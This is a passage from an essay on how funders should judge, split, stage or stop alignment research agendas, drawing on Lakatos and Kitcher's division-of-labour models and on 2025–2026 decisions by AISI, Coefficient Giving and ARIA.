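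Money also affects the record a funder judges. Lakatos thought that a brilliant school might push "any fantastic programme ahead" if a rich society paid for a few well-planned tests. Researchers on a well-funded agenda can attempt more predictions and will probably have more successes to show, so a funder should judge each agenda's successes relative to its spending.

### Programmes that came back

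Neural networks are the standard example in AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not do certain tasks, and most researchers and funders turned to other approaches. Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers. It faded again in the 1990s and returned for good after a network from Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest in 2012. A few funders sustained the work while interest was low. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, for instance, began supporting a small group under Hinton in 2004.

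The harm done by the early exit is hard to estimate. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1975, so a hundred extra teams then might have achieved little. Losing the few people who kept going would probably have done much more harm.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives a similar example from geology. Alfred Wegener's theory required continents to move, but in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move them. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston after nearly every other chemist had given it up, although that theory never recovered. People remember programmes that recovered more easily than those that didn't, so a funder can't use these examples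 to estimate how often patience succeeds.

### When progress only pauses

Sometimes a programme has no recent successes because nobody can run the tests. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that such a programme is neither progressing nor degenerating, and proposes calling it stagnant when four conditions hold: its members agree that it has gone too long without confirmed predictions; no rival is doing better; something outside the members' control, such as the cost of equipment, prevents progress; and the questions are too important to drop. The examples come from fundamental physics, where, as the philosopher Richard Dawid observes, a decisive test of a theory may not come within a scientist's career.

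Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would not qualify, because researchers can test them within days and simpler methods have outperformed them on several tasks. Theories about how a superintelligence would behave come closer to qualifying, since nobody has one to experiment on.

Branahl's category of stagnant programmes is a good reason not to call such a programme a failure, but a poor reason to keep funding it. Branahl lists continued financial support and many young researchers among the signs that a stagnant programme is still valuable, but a funder that relied on these would be treating its own past grants as evidence. The diagnosis is more useful for deciding what to fund next. If researchers are stuck because they lack an instrument, the funder should pay for that instrument, or for a substitute such as a smaller model deliberately trained to hide a goal, before paying for more theory.

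### Ten teams and two programmes

A funder asks what the next grant would add, rather than which programme is more likely to be right, as a scientist would. What a grant would add depends on how many people are already working on each programme. Kitcher showed that it can be a mistake for everyone to pursue the same approach, even when they all agree it is the better one.

Suppose a funder has ten teams and two programmes, and at most one of the programmes can succeed. With unlimited effort the stronger would succeed with probability 0.6 and the weaker with probability 0.3. Each extra team adds less than the one before. If $n$ teams join the stronger programme, one of Kitcher's formulas gives the total chance of success as

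$$0.6\left(1-e^{-kn}\right)+0.3\left(1-e^{-k(10-n)}\right)$$

where $k$ measures how quickly a programme responds to effort. Take $k=0.3$.

| Teams on the stronger programme | Teams on the weaker | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

The best split for any two prospects $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $N$ teams is

$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

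which is about 6.2 here. Now suppose that several failed predictions cut the weaker programme's prospects from 0.3 to 0.1. The best split becomes eight and two. The funder should halve its support for the weaker programme, and should end it only if the prospects fall below about 4%, when the tenth team on the stronger programme would add more than the first team on the weaker one.

That conclusion depends on a single team being able to do something useful. Kitcher also considers programmes that need a critical mass. If a programme needs ten teams to realise its full potential, then on Kitcher's second formula one team realises only about 3% of it, compared with 26% in the example above. It is then best to put all ten teams on the stronger programme. So before cutting a grant, a funder should ask how small the programme can get and still produce something, because funding it below that size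 may be worse than stopping.

Alignment methods also differ from Kitcher's rivals in that more than one can work. If success in one programme were independent of success in the other, the best split in the original example would be seven and three. That split would give a 61% chance of at least one success, only four percentage points more than backing a single programme.

A funder shouldn't count on ambition to keep a minority approach alive. In Kitcher's model, researchers who care only about winning a prize do divide themselves fairly sensibly, because they avoid a crowded programme where they would have to share the odds with too many others. With the original numbers, eight teams would choose the stronger programme and two the weaker, which is better than all ten choosing the stronger one, though not ideal. But according to a page on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive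 Labor* project, Ryan Muldoon and a colleague got qualitatively different behaviour when they slightly weakened two of the model's assumptions.

### Usefulness and deadlines

The scientists in Kitcher's model want the right answer as soon as possible. Funders of alignment research are also in a hurry, but they usually want something people can use before AI systems become much more dangerous. A linear probe that catches harmful requests is worth paying for even if nobody knows how the AI model represents harm. The defence of written reasoning led to correct predictions while the practice it defends became less useful, so a progressive record doesn't guarantee that the next grant will improve safety much.

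Kitcher's model of choosing between two theories shows how a deadline can make it better to back only one. Suppose the stronger theory has a 60% chance of being true and its rival 40%. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth 1 and putting everyone on the false one is worth −1, so backing only the stronger theory is worth $0.6-0.4=0.2$ on average. Suppose also that supporting both gives an 80% chance of settling which is true. If there is plenty of time to use the answer, settling the question might be worth 0.9, so supporting both is worth $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. If the answer would come almost too late, settling the question might be worth only 0.2, so supporting both is worth $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, and the funder should back only the stronger theory.

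But this assumes that backing the wrong theory only wastes effort. In alignment, it could also lead developers to rely on a safety method that doesn't work. If that outcome is worth −3 instead of −1, backing only the stronger theory is worth $0.6-1.2=-0.6$, and supporting both is better even when the answer comes late. A short deadline is therefore a good reason to drop an agenda that can't deliver in time, but not to fund only one of those that can.

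Funding a variety of agendas only helps if they could fail for different reasons. Ten teams building ten different sparse autoencoders all depend on the assumption that sparse features are worth finding. A funder who moved three of those teams to debate, or to monitoring what models do, would be better protected if that assumption is wrong.

### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund backed by several governments, companies and charities, in July 2025. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria. A proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team should be able to deliver it. None of the criteria requires applicants to say what result would count against their central idea. "Innovative" includes going beyond incremental improvements, so a careful retest of a defended method could score badly,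 even though a funder may need one before deciding whether to stop funding the method.

According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications and funded 60 of them, in fields from learning theory to economics, from a total of £27 million. Most were to last between 6 and 24 months, with monthly payments, each made after a report on milestones. In early 2026 AISI promised to open applications for another round in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expected other academic grants. A team whose one-year project went well may therefore have to look elsewhere for funding to continue.

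In 2025 Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which gave each research area its own eligibility criteria and suggested projects. Separate criteria let a funder judge each agenda by standards that suit it, but make agendas harder to compare. Support can also end for reasons that have little to do with any one proposal. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and reasoning closed on 7 February 2026, and eighteen days later the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had, but expected to fund fewer than planned.

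The clearest case of a redirected programme is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In 2024, it was originally meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check those guarantees. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine learning.

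ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected. Many of the abilities the award was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. When a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", he quickly agreed.

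No experiment had gone against the programme. ARIA stopped funding it because it expected the money to achieve less than it had first thought, and in Kitcher's model a funder also decides by how much its money will achieve. ARIA also made a prediction that people can check, that general-purpose models will be able to do this work without a dedicated team.

A second change is harder to judge. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, confirms that the £18 million went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. That may be a wise use of the money, but securing software would not show that the original plan could have worked, and nobody should later count it as a success for that plan. Ammann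 also expects the most consequential applications to come from other people after the programme ends in 2027, so ARIA will need an earlier sign of whether the new plan is working.

Laboratories make similar choices about what their own staff work on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders less priority after getting negative results with them, and Anthropic's team has moved towards work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

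### Grants in stages

A funder who doubts an agenda could fund a short first stage instead of rejecting the agenda or funding it in full. The applicants would write their own prediction, using something like the one-page rebuttal form, and test it during that stage. The funder would then make the next stage depend on the result.

A team can reach an ordinary milestone, such as "train the detector on three models", whether or not its central idea is right, but a prediction such as "the detector will catch 80% of lies on the third model" can fail even if the team does everything well. ARIA asked applicants for the cancelled award to propose technical milestones, which its staff would help to finalise.

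Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of working, would cost £1 million, and would be worth £4 million to the funder if it worked. A single grant loses £200,000 on average. Now suppose a first stage costing £100,000 includes a test that the agenda would pass 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. It passes with probability $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32$, and a pass raises the chance that it works to 50%. If the funder pays the remaining £900,000 only after a pass, the average result is

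$$0.32\times(0.5\times4-0.9)-0.1\approx0.25$$

or a gain of about £250,000. Putting a price on alignment research is guesswork, but the direction is clear. Stages can make it reasonable to fund an agenda that would not deserve a single large grant.

The obvious way to cheat is to predict something safe. A funder can discourage this by asking critics for their own probability before the test. If the applicants give the prediction a probability $a$ and the critics give it $c$, the applicants score

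$$\log_2\frac{a}{c}\ \text{ if it comes true},\qquad \log_2\frac{1-a}{1-c}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

| Prediction | Applicants | Critics | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Risky | 80% | 30% | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| Long shot | 20% | 5% | +2.0 | −0.2 |

Under this rule, applicants gain nothing by predicting what everyone expects. They do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe, so exaggerating doesn't help them. Applicants who admit that bold work is a long shot lose very little if it fails, whereas an ordinary pass-or-fail milestone would penalize work with a one-in-five chance of success four times out of five.

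Applicants could still beat the rule by running the test in secret first, so the funder needs data the applicants haven't seen. Critics might give careless or hostile figures, so the funder should keep a record of their scores too. A handful of predictions is weak evidence about anyone, since an honest team can easily be unlucky twice. The funder should therefore pay in full for tests that a team carries out and reports properly, whatever the result, and use the scores only when deciding on the next stage. If people could lose their salaries over a single failure, they would have a strong reason to hide it.

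Teams may also rename a failed agenda and apply again. A funder can guard against this by filing its records by central claim instead of project title. It should also allow the appeal Lakatos describes, because a test can be faulty. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, and the applicants should have to say what was wrong with the test.

Some good work doesn't fit into stages. Theorists can sometimes promise to prove or refute a particular statement, but they can't promise a date, and a six-month deadline might push them towards an easier problem. A funder could set aside perhaps a fifth of its budget for people whose judgement it trusts, without asking them for predictions. It could also randomly assign similar proposals to staged or ordinary grants and compare the results a few years later.

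A funder that stops paying for an agenda can still make it easier to revive. A final grant for a few months would let the team publish its code, data and trained models, along with a list of what it tried that failed. Anyone who later thinks of the idea the agenda lacked could start from this material.
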